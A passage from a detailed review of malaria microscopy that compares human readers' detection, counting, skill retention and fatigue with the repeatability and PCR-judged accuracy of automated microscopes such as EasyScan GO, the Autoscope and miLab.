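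Senior readers have similar trouble with counting. *Developing standards for malaria microscopy* (Ashraf, Kao and colleagues, 2012) describes WHO's five-day assessments in 14 Asian and Pacific countries, which combine an examination with revision. By the end, readers identified 82% of slides correctly, but only 42% of their counts fell within 25% of the true value. Country averages for counting ranged from 21% to 58%. Each course cost about $12,000–17,000 for roughly 12 people, or $1,000–1,400 per reader, excluding the upkeep of the slide collection.

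### How skill fades

The few follow-up studies suggest that readers who continue to see malaria retain most of what they learned. In Uganda, *Improved clinical and laboratory skills after team-based, malaria case management training* reports a sensitivity of 49% before training, 71% six weeks later and 84% after a year. In Rwanda, parasite density scores rose from 53% to 87% with training and were slightly lower four months later, according to the website Malaria Matters. Counting may be the first skill to decline. When MalariaCare tested 11 district supervisors in Mali some time after their course, their counting scores had dropped.

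Keeping readers accurate is harder where malaria has nearly gone but travellers still bring it back. Jiangsu Province in eastern China has had no local transmission since 2011, yet it recorded 355 imported cases in 2014. *The challenge of maintaining microscopist capacity at basic levels for malaria elimination* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of 52 readers in Nantong, a prefecture in Jiangsu. Each reader had eight minutes per slide to examine five slides, one for each of the four main species and one negative. Staff at county disease-control centres averaged 90 points out of 100, county hospital staff 82.5, and township hospital staff 57.9. Almost a quarter of the 523 patients recorded in Nantong since 2000 had first sought help at a township or village clinic, and none of those clinics had confirmed a case.

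The township readers may have lost skill or may never have been good, and a single test cannot show which. Fewer of them had a bachelor's degree (20%, against 47% in the county centres), and the province's yearly refresher courses are aimed mainly at county staff. County readers also saw few cases but scored well, which suggests that readers can stay accurate with few patients if their training continues.

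Studies from other places where malaria is disappearing have found weak readers but do not show when they became weak. *A comprehensive assessment of the malaria microscopy system of Aceh, Indonesia* reports that 96% of 432 readers scored in the two lowest grades. Readers with some microscopy training were right on 70% of slides and those without it on 61%, a far smaller gap than in the Kenyan survey. *Mentorship on malaria microscopy diagnostic service in Ethiopia* (Gidey, Nega and colleagues, 2021) describes quality as deteriorating while malaria declines, but its evidence is also a single measurement, 76% agreement with experts across 102 facilities.

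The evidence that rapid tests erode microscopy skill is even weaker. MalariaCare suggests that a switch to rapid tests may explain why fewer Zambian facilities met its microscopy standard at the last visit (88%) than at the first (94%). With 16 facilities, that is a difference of one, which is too small to support the explanation. The idea is still plausible, and the same concern applies to readers who come to rely on automated microscopes.

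Staff turnover does more visible damage. The strike and reshuffling in Kenya brought in readers who had missed the earlier visits, and MalariaCare reports the same problem in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO certificates also expire after three years. Mozambique had no certified reader for five years until 13 of 24 candidates passed after refresher courses, according to MCD's *Enhancing Malaria Diagnostic Skills*.

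Keeping a team accurate takes continual testing. *Use of Loop-Mediated Isothermal Amplification in a Resource-Saving Strategy* describes a hospital laboratory in a country without malaria that gives each of its 60 technicians eight hours of initial training and testing, then tests them for three hours four times a year. The repeat tests take 720 hours a year, not counting the training of about five new technicians annually. Sustained checking seems to improve accuracy. *Microscopy Quality Control in Médecins Sans Frontières Programs in Resource-Limited Settings* reports that 10 of 31 laboratories run by the medical charity met a target of 95% agreement with outside re-readers when slide checks began in 2005, and 45 of 47 met it in 2008. There was no comparison group, and the laboratories in the two periods were not all the same.

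### A fixed limit or a lack of support?

Most of the shortfall in detecting parasites seems to come from a lack of support for readers. At 50 parasites per µL, the lightest infection in the Kisumu test, the 200 fields that participants had to search should contain about 17 parasites, so chance explains almost none of their misses. Training cut missed infections by about 60% and false positives by about 70%, though reusing slides inflated both figures. The test itself limited readers, because it allowed five minutes for 200 fields, or 1.5 seconds per field. Bad stain and missing filter papers are also failures of support. At a few parasites per µL, the fields a reader searches may contain no parasites, and training cannot prevent those misses.

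After five days of refresher training, senior readers got 42% of their parasite counts within 25% of the reference density. A faultless reader who counted against 500 white cells would manage 85% at 500 parasites per µL. Some of that gap comes from error in the reference density, which is an average of 12 expert readings of other slides from the same blood. But even the best national group reached only 58%, so better training is unlikely to close the gap, and machines have more room to improve on people in counting than in detection.

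An automated microscope therefore has to be compared with a well-supported reader to show what it adds. In a trial, the machine usually gets good stain, steady power and an attentive operator. If it is compared with a clinic reader who has none of these, the benefits of that support will look like benefits of the machine. A health ministry may still care more about the average reader, who would otherwise be reading the slides, but then the machine should be tested with the same clinic's stain, power cuts and staff changes. Where readers cannot reach an acceptable standard of detection, MalariaCare recommends switching to rapid tests, which are cheaper than the machine, so a machine in such a clinic would also have to do better than a rapid test.

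## Do microscopists make more mistakes when they are tired?

Nobody seems to have measured how many more malaria slides microscopists misread when they are tired, although a main argument for automated microscopes is that they don't tire. Clinics that are short of stain and training may also be short of readers, which leaves one person with a long queue of slides. The few malaria studies that recorded workload found either no clear effect or more errors in the quieter clinics. In radiology, where the data are better, accuracy drops after night shifts and sometimes after a full day's work, but an hour or two of steady reading does little harm.

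### Eyes, attention and time

"Fatigue" can mean eye strain, wandering attention or too little time. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) explains that strained eyes are slower to change focus and to converge on one spot, and about 35% of radiologists report eye strain. Attention can fall during a long search, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A microscopist with too many slides may make mistakes even when wide awake, because they hurry and examine fewer fields.

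Software does not get tired, and it scans the same amount of blood however many patients are waiting. However, miLab takes 15–25 minutes per sample, so it would finish 10–16 samples in four hours if it handles one cartridge at a time. The WHO quality-assurance manual estimates that a person can read about 40 slides in that time. The operator can do other work while miLab runs. In a busy clinic, using miLab could avoid hurried reading but make patients wait longer.

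The cost of hurrying can be calculated. WHO allows six minutes to examine a negative thick film, or 3.6 seconds for each of 100 fields. It once held that a person could read 60–75 slides a day, a figure it now calls "unrealistic". Fitting that many negative slides into four hours would leave time for only about 50 fields on each, after handling and recording. Since 100 fields contain about 0.17 µL of blood, the Poisson formula gives the share of infections in which a faultless reader would see no parasite at all:

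| Parasites per µL | 100 fields | 50 fields | 20 fields | 10 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 18% | 51% | 71% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 43% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |

Microscopists who stop early therefore miss light infections but hardly any others, so stopping early can't explain why clinics in Siaya missed heavier infections. The calculation does not cover hurried readers who look at each field too briefly or accept the first purple speck as a parasite.

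### Where the limit of 30–40 slides comes from

WHO now recommends that a reader examine no more than 30–40 slides a day. Its manual estimates a reader's workload from the time each step takes: 10 seconds to find parasites in a heavy infection, 2–6 minutes in a light one, and 10 minutes to count parasites against 200 white cells. If a tenth of slides are positive and the reader doesn't count parasites, they can examine 40 in four hours. If half are positive and the reader counts parasites on every one, the total drops to 29. A reader who also takes the blood and stains the slides, at about six minutes a patient, would manage only about 20.

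WHO says it assumes four hours of reading because most patients arrive in the morning and because long continuous reading causes fatigue, which "can significantly reduce the accuracy of reading". It cites no study for the claim about fatigue. The limit is therefore mainly an estimate of how many slides fit into the time available, not a point at which anyone has seen accuracy fall.

Research guidance adds no independent evidence on whether tired microscopists make more mistakes. Dhorda and colleagues suggest about 40 slides a day and urge laboratories to manage workloads so that "operator fatigue" does not harm quality, but they refer readers to WHO's manual for more precise estimates. Odhiambo and colleagues were more cautious, limiting the experts who re-read their Kenyan slides to 20 a day.

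### Busy clinics and quiet ones

The most direct comparison of workloads comes from the Kenyan survey, in which Odhiambo and colleagues found that microscopists read 83.0% of slides correctly (404 of 487) in facilities that handled more than 10 malaria slides a day, against 88.8% (239 of 269) in the other facilities. The odds of a correct reading in the busier facilities were 0.6 times those in the quieter ones (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.1), so the data are consistent with anything from much lower odds in the busier facilities to about twice the odds.

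The survey was also a poor test of overwork because it recorded slides per facility, and most facilities had several readers. The busiest facility prepared 52 slides a day and had at least two readers. If colleagues shared the work evenly, every reader in the survey would have had fewer than 30 slides a day, which is within WHO's limit. The survey therefore compared light workloads with moderate ones.

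In Uganda, by contrast, errors were more common where technicians read fewer smears. Mutabazi, Arinaitwe and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the accuracy of malaria microscopy in private health facilities*, compared clinic results with expert readings for 321 patients in Entebbe. Where technicians read fewer than five smears a day, 31.0% of results were wrong (22 of 71), against 2.8% elsewhere (7 of 250). However, two of the 23 readers made most of the errors, and each was the only reader at their facility, so lack of skill could explain the difference just as well as lack of practice.

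For *External quality assessment of malaria microscopy* (2011), Mukadi, Gillet and colleagues sent the same test slides to 174 laboratories in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Laboratories that processed more samples each month tended to give more correct answers. This is weak evidence about tiredness, because laboratories took a median of four days to return their answers and could choose when to read the slides. The correlation may reflect practice, or the better resources of larger laboratories. About 35% of hospitals got all three diagnostic slides right, compared with 16% of health centres.

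Comparisons between clinics can't isolate the effect of fatigue. A heavy workload may tire readers, but it also gives them practice, and the busiest clinics may attract the best staff. Separating these effects requires comparing the same reader when fresh and when tired, which none of these surveys did. Schultz and colleagues looked for factors linked to accuracy in Siaya but did not include workload or time of day.

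### What radiology shows

Radiologists also search images for small abnormalities, so studies of them offer indirect evidence about microscopists. Krupinski and colleagues, whose experiments Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review, asked 40 readers to look for bone fractures in 60 cases, once before a day of clinical work and once after. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The average fell from 0.885 to 0.852, so readers would have ranked about 15 in 100 such pairs wrongly after work, up from about 12 before.

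Later experiments gave mixed results. When 44 readers searched chest scans for nodules, accuracy fell from 79% to 75% among trainees but did not change among senior radiologists. In another test, 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours were as good at detecting major fractures as 20 rested readers from earlier studies. The largest loss came after a night shift, when the accuracy of 12 radiologists fell from 0.926 to 0.806. Night work combines long hours with lost sleep, so this result is weak evidence of how a malaria reader performs at the end of a busy morning.

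A break seems to make readers feel less tired without clearly improving their accuracy. Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023), in *Take a break*, had 45 readers examine 40 sets of three-dimensional breast X-rays, which took nearly two hours. The 24 who worked without a break reported more tiredness than the 21 who had one (44% against 33%) and blinked more slowly, but both groups were 87% accurate.

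This is not strong evidence that tiredness does no harm. Median sensitivity in the group without a break fell from 100% in the first 20 cases to 90% in the second 20, although the drop was not statistically significant. The set contained only 19 cancers, about ten in each half, so a single missed cancer could account for the whole drop. Whether a reader had a break also depended almost entirely on their hospital.

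The largest test took place in routine breast screening in England, where two experts examine each woman's X-rays. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, explains that if attention falls during a batch, two readers working in the same order will both be at their worst on the same women. If one reader works backwards, each woman will have at least one relatively fresh reader, and the pair should find more cancers. The trial included over a million women, in batches of about 35. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that reversing the order made no difference to cancer detection (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06).

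A batch of 35 takes well under an hour, which may be too short for attention to fall. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the trial's time records to follow 360 experts through longer sessions. Cancer detection did not change as experts read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. False alarms fell, with experts calling back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman. The average time per woman dropped from 74 to 55 seconds.

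The idea of a vigilance decrement came from wartime radar operators, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30–45 minutes. A radar signal appears only briefly, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. The English experts also chose when to rest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their findings to apply best to other self-paced work in radiology and pathology. Malaria microscopy is self-paced in a quiet laboratory, but much less so when feverish patients are waiting.

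### When almost every slide is negative

Searchers tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain this with a model in which searchers decide whether each suspicious object is a target and when to stop looking. When targets are rare, people stop sooner and demand stronger evidence before reporting one, though they can tell targets from harmless objects just as well. The researchers think something similar happens as a reading session goes on. In a Norwegian cancer screening programme, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found fell by about 5%.

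A malaria reader in a low-transmission area may examine dozens of slides, at 100 fields each, without seeing a parasite. The model predicts that such a reader will miss more light infections and raise fewer false alarms. But surveys in these areas have mostly found too many false alarms. *Low quality of routine microscopy for malaria* reports that routine readers in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, called 178 of 335 slides positive, while experts found parasites on only 7. So the routine readers must have called at least 52% of the negative slides positive.

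Raw counts of errors can mislead because there are few infections to miss where malaria is rare. But the clinics in Entebbe also had a higher rate of false positives than of missed infections. They missed 2 of 48 infections (4%) and reported malaria in 27 of 273 uninfected patients (10%).

One possible reason is that the model depends on what readers expect to find. A reader who believes that most fevers are malaria, and who never learns which results were wrong, has no reason to become cautious. Another is that some readers may be unfamiliar with real parasites. In the Kenyan survey by Odhiambo and colleagues, readers who had worked where malaria is common were right on 95% of slides and other readers on 76%, although the comparison does not adjust for differences in training.

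The rare-target effect may matter more once readers have learned to avoid false alarms. During the Kenyan pilot programme, specificity rose while sensitivity fell, as would be expected if readers began to require stronger evidence before calling a slide positive. The cause is uncertain, however, because there were few positive slides and there were staff changes. An automated microscope would not drift in this way, because its noise threshold stays the same however rare malaria becomes.

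### How to measure fatigue in malaria readers

The software in automated microscopes does not make fatigue errors, but the size of the benefit is unknown. Findings from radiology give good reason to expect some benefit during long shifts and night work. The evidence is weak for an ordinary morning of 20–40 slides, and much of the overdiagnosis in low-transmission areas probably has causes other than fatigue.

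A study modelled on the breast-screening trial could test this. Two readers could examine the same tray of slides in opposite orders, so that each slide has one early and one late reading, which would cancel out differences in difficulty. A camera on the microscope could record the time and the number of fields examined. On some days readers would take as long as they liked, to test attention, and on others they would have to finish 60 slides in four hours, to test the effect of hurrying. A short eye test before and after each session would show whether eye strain accompanied the errors.

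Most slides in the tray should be negative, and the positive ones should have about 20–200 parasites per µL, because even a tired microscopist can easily read a heavily infected slide. Researchers should also hide the test slides among routine work, since people who know they are being studied may try harder. Airport security does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to real baggage scans.

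If tiredness lowers sensitivity for light infections from 80% to 70%, the study would need about 290 early and 290 late readings of infected slides to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If one slide in ten is infected, that makes 5,800 readings in total, or a little over seven days' work for 20 readers at 40 slides a day each. The study would need somewhat more readings in practice, because one person's readings tend to resemble each other. Running the same slides through an automated microscope would then show whether it misses fewer infections than a tired reader.

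## Does an automated microscope give the same result twice?

An automated microscope gives the same result each time it analyses the same pictures. But when an operator scans the slide again, the device takes new pictures, and the result can change. In the main published test of repeat scans, about one in five pairs of parasite densities probably differed by more than a factor of two, roughly double the rate expected between two experienced human readers.

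### Four ways to repeat a reading

A laboratory can repeat a reading from four different points, and more can change the further back it starts.

| Repetition | What can change |
|---|---|
| Reanalysis: the same software on the same saved images | Normally nothing |
| Rescan: the same slide on the same device | Fields photographed, focus, lighting, immersion oil, age of the stain |
| Second device: the same slide on another device of the same model | Everything in a rescan, plus the camera, lamp and lens |
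| New slide: a fresh film from the same blood | Everything in a rescan, plus the amount of blood, how evenly it spreads, and the staining |

An automated microscope is normally guaranteed to give the same result only when it reanalyses the same images, because a trained neural network applies fixed arithmetic to each image. Rounding can differ slightly between computers, but this matters only for an object whose score falls almost exactly on the cut-off. *Fully-automated patient-level malaria assessment on field-prepared thin blood film microscopy images* (Delahunt, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2019) lists "replicable" results among the advantages of software over human readers. This is true of reanalysis, but the paper reports no test of rescanning slides.

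A rescan seldom covers exactly the same blood. In *Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO* (Das, Vongpromek and colleagues, 2022), the device photographed 144 fields, covering about 6.6 mm², or 6% of a standard thick film. A second scan that starts a few millimetres away will therefore include different parasites. In *Performance of a fully‐automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation slide set* (Horning, Delahunt and colleagues, 2021), operators chose the scan area by hand. Focus can also vary. In that study, the device rejected one thick film as out of focus, then read it successfully on a second scan.

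Slides change with time. *Automated microscopy for routine malaria diagnosis* (Torres, Bachman and colleagues, 2018) reports that when 70 slides from Peruvian clinics were rechecked five to eight months after staff made them, three were unreadable because of deposits from the deteriorating stain.

### Repeat scans of EasyScan GO

Das and colleagues tested EasyScan GO at 11 sites in 11 countries in 2018 and 2019. The software read only thick films. Staff scanned slides twice on their own device, and a reference laboratory in Bangkok scanned some of them on another device. The developer paid for the study and donated the devices.

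When the same device measured each slide twice, the second parasite density was between 0.33 and 2.92 times the first for about 95% of 726 slides. When two devices measured the same slides, the range was 0.14 to 7.89 times for 222 slides. A measurement of 3,000 parasites per µL on the clinic's device could therefore be anywhere from about 400 to 24,000 on the one in Bangkok.

The average difference was close to zero in both comparisons, so neither the second scan nor the second device read consistently higher. As with human counts, the errors would largely cancel out in a survey but not in one patient's results.

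These figures include more than the effect of rescanning. Some sites did the second scan straight after the first, but others waited until they had enrolled every patient, which gave the stain time to change. Slides for the second device also had to be sent to Bangkok. If the 222 slides resembled the 726, about 70% of the variance between devices came from the change of device, the journey and the delay, and the rest from rescanning. Das and colleagues do not separate these causes.

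### Are human readers more consistent?

For a rough comparison, the table below includes the thick-film counts of the experienced readers in the study by Bowers and colleagues. The values in the last column were calculated by assuming that the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Range of ratios between two densities (about 95% of pairs) | Pairs that differ more than twofold |
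|---|---|---|
| EasyScan GO, same slide, same device | 0.33–2.92 | 22% |
| EasyScan GO, same slide, two devices | 0.14–7.89 | 50% |
| Two experienced readers, separate slides from the same blood | 0.43–2.35 | 11% |

Each human reader counted a separately prepared slide, whereas the device scanned the same slide twice, so the differences between readers include variation between films. This put the readers at a disadvantage, but in other ways their task was easier. They worked in specialist laboratories and some recounted when results disagreed, while the slides for EasyScan GO came from 11 countries and varied in quality.

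Parasite density does not clearly explain the gap either. Bowers and colleagues included no very light infections, but these were also uncommon in the EasyScan GO study, where expert readers found fewer than 200 parasites per µL on 11% of the positive slides and more than 2,000 on 71%.

Human readers did worse in the survey by Kilian and colleagues, where their repeat counts varied about as widely as those from two EasyScan GO devices. But that survey included many light infections, and counts varied less in heavier ones. Bowers and colleagues put the boundary for heavier infections at 5,000 parasites per µL and Billo and colleagues put it at 500, so it is uncertain how heavy an infection must be before readers agree more closely.

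The evidence does not support the claim that automated parasite densities vary less than human ones, at least for this version of EasyScan GO. Two scans of a slide on the same device agreed somewhat less closely than two good readers did, and scans on different devices agreed much less closely.

### How much of the spread is chance?

Chance can explain little of the variation between scans because EasyScan GO examined so much blood, between 0.125 and 0.75 µL per slide. At 200 parasites per µL, a scan of 0.5 µL should include about 100 parasites. With that many parasites, the ratio of the densities from two faultless scans of different areas would fall between 0.76 and 1.32 about 95% of the time. The table gives approximate ranges for faultless readings at other densities. The ranges for human readers assume a count against 500 white cells on the thick film, except at 20,000 parasites per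 µL, where they assume a check of 2,000 red cells on the thin film.

| True density (parasites per µL) | Two human readers | Two EasyScan GO scans, 0.5 µL each | Two miLab runs, 200,000 red cells each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.45–2.21 | 0.76–1.32 | 0.38–2.66 |
| 2,000 | 0.76–1.32 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.73–1.36 |
| 20,000 | 0.38–2.66 | 0.95–1.05 | 0.91–1.10 |

Chance alone could produce the range of 0.33 to 2.92 on one device only if a typical scan included as few as about six parasites. With 0.5 µL scanned, that is about 13 parasites per µL, far below the density on most of these slides. Very light infections would vary this much, but there were too few of them to account for the overall range.

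Delahunt and colleagues provide a way to think about the remaining variation. They show that the relative error in a density, apart from chance and errors in counting blood cells, has two parts:

relative error = Δs ÷ s + Δf ÷ (s × P)

Here s is the share of true parasites that the software usually finds, and Δs is how far the share on this slide departs from it. Δf is how far the number of false parasites per µL departs from the expected number, and P is the true density. Delahunt and colleagues derived the formula to explain differences between thin-film slides, but the same reasoning applies to two scans of one thick film.

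A change in the share of parasites found causes the same percentage error at any density, while extra artefacts matter less as density rises. If the software usually finds 90% of parasites but finds only 60% in a slightly blurred scan, the reported density will be a third too low whether the patient has 200 parasites per µL or 20,000. Five extra false parasites per 1,000 white cells add about 44 parasites per µL, which is a 22% error at 200 parasites per µL and a negligible one at 20,000. Most of the slides in the EasyScan GO study had high densities, so changes in the share of parasites found are a more likely cause of the spread than changes in the number of artefacts.

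Uneven films are another likely cause. O'Meara and colleagues found that white cells are spread less evenly than parasites. Two patches of one film can therefore give different parasite densities even if the software makes no mistakes.

To find out whether EasyScan GO could save time by scanning less blood, Horning and colleagues re-analysed 70 of the 400 fields they had photographed on each thick film. Focus, lighting and software were the same in both analyses, so the comparison also shows the effect of the choice of fields. The diagnosis and species stayed the same for every slide, but the parasite densities were 0.7 to 2.3 times the original ones.

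Chance probably explains the lower end of that range but not the upper end. The 70 fields would contain about 1,400 white cells on average, equivalent to 0.175 µL of blood. Even at 80 parasites per µL, chance would seldom make the density from the smaller sample more than 1.6 times the original. A result 2.3 times as high suggests that the parasites or white cells were unevenly spread.

### When the diagnosis changes

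Das and colleagues report how much parasite densities differed between repeat measurements, but not how often a slide changed from positive to negative. A comparison of logarithms cannot include such slides, because zero has no logarithm. The omission matters because the diagnosis decides whether a patient is treated.

A diagnosis is most likely to change between scans when the count is near the noise threshold. Suppose the threshold is six suspected parasites per 1,000 white cells, and a slide averages five. Two scans of different areas will disagree about 36% of the time if each covers 1,000 white cells, and about 21% of the time if each covers 6,000. The EasyScan GO scans ranged from 1,000 to 6,000 white cells, so a thinly spread film can make the diagnosis less repeatable even when the software works as intended.

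Torres and colleagues often got different results when they scanned the same slide on two units of the Autoscope, an earlier prototype from the group that developed EasyScan GO's software. In 2016 they tested the device at two clinics in the Peruvian Amazon, San Juan and Santa Clara. One Autoscope scanned each slide at the clinic, and another scanned it again at a laboratory in Iquitos. The two devices gave different results for 48 of 300 slides from San Juan (16%) and 168 of 400 from Santa Clara (42%).

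"Discordant" probably means that one device called the slide positive and the other negative, though the paper does not define it. The clinic devices called about 38% of slides positive at each site. If the second device called a similar share positive, kappa would be about 0.66 for San Juan and only 0.11 for Santa Clara, where the devices would have agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

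The amount of blood on the slide explains part of the difference between the clinics. The Autoscope scanned a fixed area of film and needed at least 600 white cells in that area to work as its developers intended. About 84% of San Juan slides met this condition, but only 39% of Santa Clara slides did. Among slides on which the two devices agreed, the correlation between their densities was 0.90 for San Juan and 0.41 for Santa Clara. When the analysis included only slides with more than 600 white cells, the correlations rose to 0.95 and 0.71.

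Human readers agreed far more often on the same slides. Clinic staff and expert readers at the Iquitos laboratory gave the same diagnosis on 298 of 300 slides from San Juan and 387 of 400 from Santa Clara. Despite this agreement, the experts missed 32% of the infections that PCR detected at San Juan and 58% at Santa Clara.

### A new film for every test

miLab raises a different question, because it makes its own films. Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites*, describe how each test uses a cartridge that the operator then throws away. Repeating a miLab test therefore normally means making a new film from the same blood, which tests the whole process.

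Noul, the manufacturer, has tested whether the films are consistent. In *Embedded-deep-learning-based sample-to-answer device for on-site malaria diagnosis* (2024), Bae, Shin and colleagues made 20 films from each of seven blood samples. The number of red cells per field varied by less than 10% (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and the colour of the stained cells varied by less than 5%.

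Uniform staining should help the software, which identifies parasites partly by colour. But the number of red cells per field has little direct effect on the measured parasite density, because miLab keeps scanning until it reaches its target number of cells. Bae and colleagues do not report whether repeated films gave the same parasite count or diagnosis.

Researchers sometimes call a device reproducible after only comparing it with another method. Addae and colleagues write that the small number of disagreements between miLab and expert-checked microscopy (19 of 300 samples) underlines the device's reproducibility. But each method was used only once, so the comparison measures agreement between the two methods. A device could agree well with microscopy on average and still give a different density on a second run.

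Operators can also reintroduce variation. In Sudan, miLab marked 128 of 190 patients as suspected cases, and its operators changed 24 of these to negative after looking at the images. Another operator might have changed a different number, but Abdel Hamid and colleagues do not report a second, independent review.

There seem to be few repeatability tests of automated malaria microscopes, and no published study appears to have run the same blood through miLab twice and compared the results. Evaluations such as *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings*, which covered 400 samples in 2021–2024, compare miLab with microscopy and PCR.

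*Evaluating Plasmodium falciparum automatic detection and parasitemia estimation* tests the repeatability of another system, MALARIS, which counts infected cells in photographs of thin films. The researchers photographed ten fields for each of 14 patients and compared the parasite densities calculated from different sets of one to five fields. The comparison shows how much the choice of fields affects the result, but only in heavy infections, because every patient had at least 0.7% of red cells infected, or about 35,000 parasites per µL. It does not show whether the result changes when someone photographs the slide again.

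*A comprehensive evaluation of an artificial intelligence based digital pathology* describes a more complete test, planned for intestinal worms. The same scanner will examine a slide more than once, and other scanners will then examine the same slide. Human readers will follow the same procedure. The researchers expect agreement of at least 99% for the automated system. A malaria version would also need new slides from the same blood, and enough light infections to show how often the diagnosis changes.

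### Software updates change old results

Even reanalysing the same images gives the same result only if the software stays the same. During the EasyScan GO study, the devices ran software version 1.11.6. When the study ended, the sites re-analysed their saved images with version 1.15.17b, which Das and colleagues used for the repeat densities they reported. Specificity and density estimates both improved. Because the images were the same, the improvement came from the software alone, and some patients' results must have differed between the two versions.

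A software update that improves accuracy can make results less comparable over time. If a drug trial updated the software between two measurements of patients' parasite densities, part of the measured change could come from the update. The trial could avoid this by using one version throughout, or by saving every image and running them all through the same version at the end.

Updates can also affect how much two scans vary. After their study, Horning and colleagues changed EasyScan GO to stop scanning once it had covered enough fields and white cells, which saves time but leaves fewer parasites to count. On miLab, the operator can choose how many red cells to examine and how suspicious a cell must look before the software calls it infected. Two identical devices with different settings could therefore give different diagnoses from the same images. The same would be true if developers set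 a separate noise threshold for each clinic, which Das and colleagues suggest as a temporary way to cope with differences in slide quality. Comparing parasite densities from two clinics would then require a record of each device's software version and settings.

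## How accurate are automated readings compared with human ones?

Only comparison with an outside standard, such as PCR, can reveal an error that the software makes on every scan. Judged by PCR, the better automated microscopes find about as many infections as good human readers, and in the latest trial miLab found more. EasyScan GO and its predecessor give many more false positives than human readers do. Automated microscopes are still weak at counting parasites, and in the miLab trial the device's parasite densities averaged almost four times lower than the microscopists'.

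### What counts as the truth

When expert microscopy is the reference standard, a machine can equal the experts but cannot outscore them, because every disagreement counts as the machine's error. Suppose 100 of 200 patients are infected. Expert microscopists find 80 of the infections, and a machine finds the same 80 plus 10 more, with no false positives from either. The experts score 100% by definition, as would a machine that made exactly the same mistakes. The better machine's 10 extra detections count as false positives, so its measured specificity is only 92% (110 of 120).

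Using PCR as the reference standard can reveal errors by both the machine and the experts, but PCR also detects infections that neither can see. In a survey of more than 900 people in southern Benin, PCR found infections in 53.8% and microscopy in only 23.4%. PCR can also stay positive for a week or two after successful treatment because parasite DNA remains in the blood. The sensitivity of automated or human microscopy against PCR therefore depends heavily on how many very light or recently treated infections the sample contains. Comparing figures from different studies is of little use for this reason, and it is better to compare a machine with human readers on the same samples.

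Infections too light for microscopy may still cause slight changes in the blood that show on a slide. Bourriez, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of malaria infection from parasite-free blood smears*, photographed thin films from people in the Benin survey in whom a reader had seen no parasites. Half of the 632 slides came from people with a positive PCR. The best of several neural networks classified 62% of the slides correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its sensitivity was 67% and its specificity 57%, so it would wrongly classify more than four in ten uninfected people as having malaria. The red cells of infected people seemed slightly rounder and paler in the centre, but other kinds of anaemia might look the same. Bourriez and colleagues chose the best network by its score on these slides, which probably overstates its accuracy.

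### The first devices

In 2012, *Performance of a malaria microscopy image analysis slide reading device* reported the results of testing a scanner with shape- and colour-matching software on WHO's 55-slide examination. The device correctly identified whether parasites were present on 30 of 40 slides (75%), against an average of 80% for 101 human readers who had taken the same kind of test. With so few slides, that gap could easily be due to chance. The device did slightly better than people at naming species (45% against 36%) but much worse at counting parasites. Only one of its 15 counts fell within 25% of the reference density, against a quarter of the human counts. It usually overcounted, reporting 5,320 parasites per µL on one slide where the experts' median was 340.

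The device did far better on slides from a household survey in Equatorial Guinea. It found all 13 infections and called 100 of 106 uninfected people negative. The team had started with 140 slides, each read by at least six experts, and dropped the 21 on which more than one expert disagreed with the rest. On nine of the dropped slides, at least half of the experts had seen parasites. The device called only two of those nine positive, so counting all nine as infections would cut its sensitivity from 100% to 68% (15 of 22). Those infections were very light, and some may not have been real. The team had collected blood for PCR, which could have shown which were real, but decided that the test was not worth the cost.

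Torres and colleagues used PCR when they tested the Autoscope in Peru in 2016. They compared the device with the expert microscopists at the Iquitos laboratory.

| Clinic | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Juan | Autoscope | 72% | 85% |
| San Juan | Expert microscopy | 68% | 100% |
| Santa Clara | Autoscope | 52% | 70% |
| Santa Clara | Expert microscopy | 42% | 97% |

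The Autoscope's sensitivity was higher at both clinics, but this is probably not because it saw more parasites. A device that calls 15% of uninfected people positive because of artefacts will probably do the same for about 15% of the infected people whose parasites it can't see, and each of these lucky hits counts as a success. If s is the sensitivity and f is the share of uninfected people called positive, a rough estimate of the share of infections that the device really detects is:

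(s − f) ÷ (1 − f)

At San Juan, this estimate is 67% for the Autoscope and 68% for the microscopists. At Santa Clara, where many slides had too little blood for the device, it is 31% for the Autoscope and 40% for the microscopists. The estimate assumes that artefacts are as common on infected slides as on clean ones.

Two of the team's observations fit this explanation. The Autoscope and the microscopists mostly missed the same light infections. On slides with more than 1,000 white cells, the Autoscope's specificity matched the microscopists' at about 98%, but its sensitivity was only 60%. Torres and colleagues conclude that trained microscopists performed better.

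The device was also much worse than the experts at recognising *P. falciparum*, the species that kills most often. Among the 21 patients at San Juan in whom PCR found *P. falciparum*, the Autoscope identified it in 33% and the experts in 62%. Among the 52 at Santa Clara, the figures were 4% and 31%. Most of the patients had *P. vivax*, so a device that tends to report that species can score reasonably well overall while missing the distinction that matters most for treatment.

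### EasyScan GO in an examination and in a hospital

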